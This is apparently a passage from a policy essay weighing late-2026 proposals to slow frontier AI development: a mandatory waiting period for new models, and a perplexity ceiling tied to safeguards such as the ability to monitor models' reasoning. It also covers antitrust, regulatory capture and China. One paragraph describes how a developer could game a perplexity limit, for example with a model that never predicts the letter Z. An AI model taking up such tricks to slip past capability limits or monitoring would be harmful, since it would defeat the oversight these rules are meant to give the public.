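During a 60-day wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, so their work slows but doesn't stop. Suppose the old model makes them 2.0 times as productive as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them 2.2 times as productive. During the wait, they work about 9% slower than they would with the new model. The rule applies again to each new model, so the losses add up, and they grow if each model is a bigger improvement than the one before.

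*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan also used. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very wide ranges. Both estimates also rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

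Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would produce a delay of a little over six months, and a full year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. Gould and Bostock's figures suggest that each extra day of waiting adds slightly less delay than the one before, so the wait would probably have to be longer than that. The proposed law could still produce a year's delay, but only if the agency used its power to extend the wait.

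Lifland also assumes that the rule would cover every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, it would cover only significantly more capable models, so a developer could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. To prevent this, an agency would have to add up the steps, for instance by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait.

Even so, the waiting period may slow AI progress more than Anthropic's better-known delay. Lifland's modelling suggests that postponing pretraining by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

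Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is close to the common rule in Gan's model. Officials could count chips more easily than they could measure capabilities, and they would not have to judge whether a company's safeguards had kept up with its models. But companies could move the spare chips back into research as soon as the cap ended, and progress would then jump.

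#### Will Congress pass it?

Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want an AI bill and could pass one, but that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. He could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Some supporters of regulation also want to go much further than Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

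### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's proposal would limit AI capability rather than the speed of research. In their statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI makes the structural argument itself, saying that the standards must be shared so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage.

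A limit of this kind needs a measure that applies to every company. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, then

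log-perplexity = −(average of ln p over all the tokens).

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's models have gone from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. This means the probability they give the right token has typically risen from about 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score they won't go below until they have, for example, a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

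#### Comparing one company's score with another's

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which affects their scores. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its scores look better. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln p of 1,040 each. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 1,600 scores 0.65 and appears to have already passed the danger zone.

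That problem is fairly easy to fix. An outside body could test every model on the same secret passages and divide its total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on text with that letter would be infinite and it would satisfy any lower limit on perplexity. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would need to inspect a company's training methods and data to find subtler ones.

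#### What the measure leaves out

Perplexity measures pretraining, whereas much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning afterwards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived and the ECI accelerated during that period. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement.

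A limit might work better now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. But Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through reinforcement learning. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the agreement, much of the lost progress could come back very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a weak common limit would at least give developers something to strengthen.

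Neither the limit nor the date has been set yet. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki also did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Of the two companies' proposals, Amodei's is much closer to a working rule because it would give a government agency the power to say no.

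### Would a common rule protect the companies that ask for it?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to keep competitors out. In his classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler used the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

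Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he said "It's Skynet with a press office" and complained that large developers with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also argued that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it.

Amodei answered Sacks in 2025 by pointing to California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. That law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes start-ups. The law Amodei himself proposes also leaves other checks in place if a federal agency fails. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

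The waiting period would also hurt Anthropic a lot, because Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems and the company would have to work with an older model. But a rule that hurts a large company can still help it compete if it hurts smaller companies more. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, for example, that would be about 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 10% of the revenue of a company at California's threshold. Setting fees in proportion to revenue, or funding the auditors publicly, would remove most of that advantage.

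#### A freeze or a ceiling?

Some critics also fear that a freeze would keep today's leaders ahead, but that depends on the kind of limit. A ban on large training runs would keep them ahead, because companies that had already finished theirs would still have the best models. A ceiling on capability would let followers catch up, because the leader would have to stop there. Anthropic's waiting period has a similar effect, because it covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law defined the frontier across the whole industry, a follower could use its new model immediately, while the leader would have to wait.

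A ceiling might still entrench companies in the market. If everyone had equally capable models, customers would choose on price and convenience, which would suit Google and Meta, with their billions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have more to lose from that than a small company far below the ceiling, which is a reason to doubt that regulatory capture fully explains their proposals.

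### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to restrict output, courts normally condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good. An agreement between AI developers to delay better models could look very much like an agreement to restrict output.

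Good motives may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An engineering society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that arguments about the dangers of competition should be taken to Congress. Trump's signature on the Accord doesn't change this, because a president can't suspend a statute by signing a voluntary agreement.

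Companies have more freedom when they act separately. Anthropic could commit itself to evaluators, and OpenAI could do the same, without either promising the other anything. Shared safety tests also carry fairly little legal risk, because courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against any harm to competition. OpenAI's limits are riskier because developers would jointly promise not to build a better product. They could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue, or ask Congress to authorise the agreement. A law like Amodei's would avoid this risk, since a company that obeys a legal limit has not conspired with anyone.

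### How long could an American rule last without China?

A US law would not bind developers in China. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would tighten chip controls.

Much of the disagreement about China is really about how much time safety research needs. The proposed waiting period would give safety researchers perhaps four to six months, less than the American lead of about seven. The United States could therefore adopt it even if China didn't slow down at all, though little of the lead would remain. A year's delay would be safe only if Chinese developers slowed down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that they would to some extent,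 and concludes that the United States might be able to regulate without an agreement.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower progress, far more than any estimate of the lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

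### Do rivals copy restraint?

Developers have sometimes matched one another's safety commitments without a law requiring it, as OpenAI did with safety frameworks and promised to do with embedded evaluators. Amodei describes one way this happens. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and have several employers to choose from.

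These commitments were public, so rivals and recruits could see who had made them. They were also easy to adopt, since a framework takes some staff time and giving evaluators access does not require a year's delay. A leader's restraint can therefore change what rivals do when it is visible and easy to copy.

OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores is a harder test, because competitors can use the scores to judge how well its pretraining is going. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback and published them anyway. No rival appears to have released comparable figures by early December, though rivals had only two weeks to prepare them.

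No developer has yet been shown to slow down because a rival did. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic did not cite that pause as a reason for its own delay in November, and no rival has matched Anthropic's delay. OpenAI also complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, so even a company willing to slow down in return would not have known what to match.

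Biologists once paused some of their research together without a law requiring it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers seem to have complied until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards. But the field was small, much of its money came from public grants, and few companies had anything at stake. A biologist who waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI developer could lose billions of dollars in sales.

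Anthropic's 14-day wait would be an easier place to start, and embedded evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to it. No other developer appears to have adopted one. Google's response would be especially informative, because Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process the wait is meant to slow.
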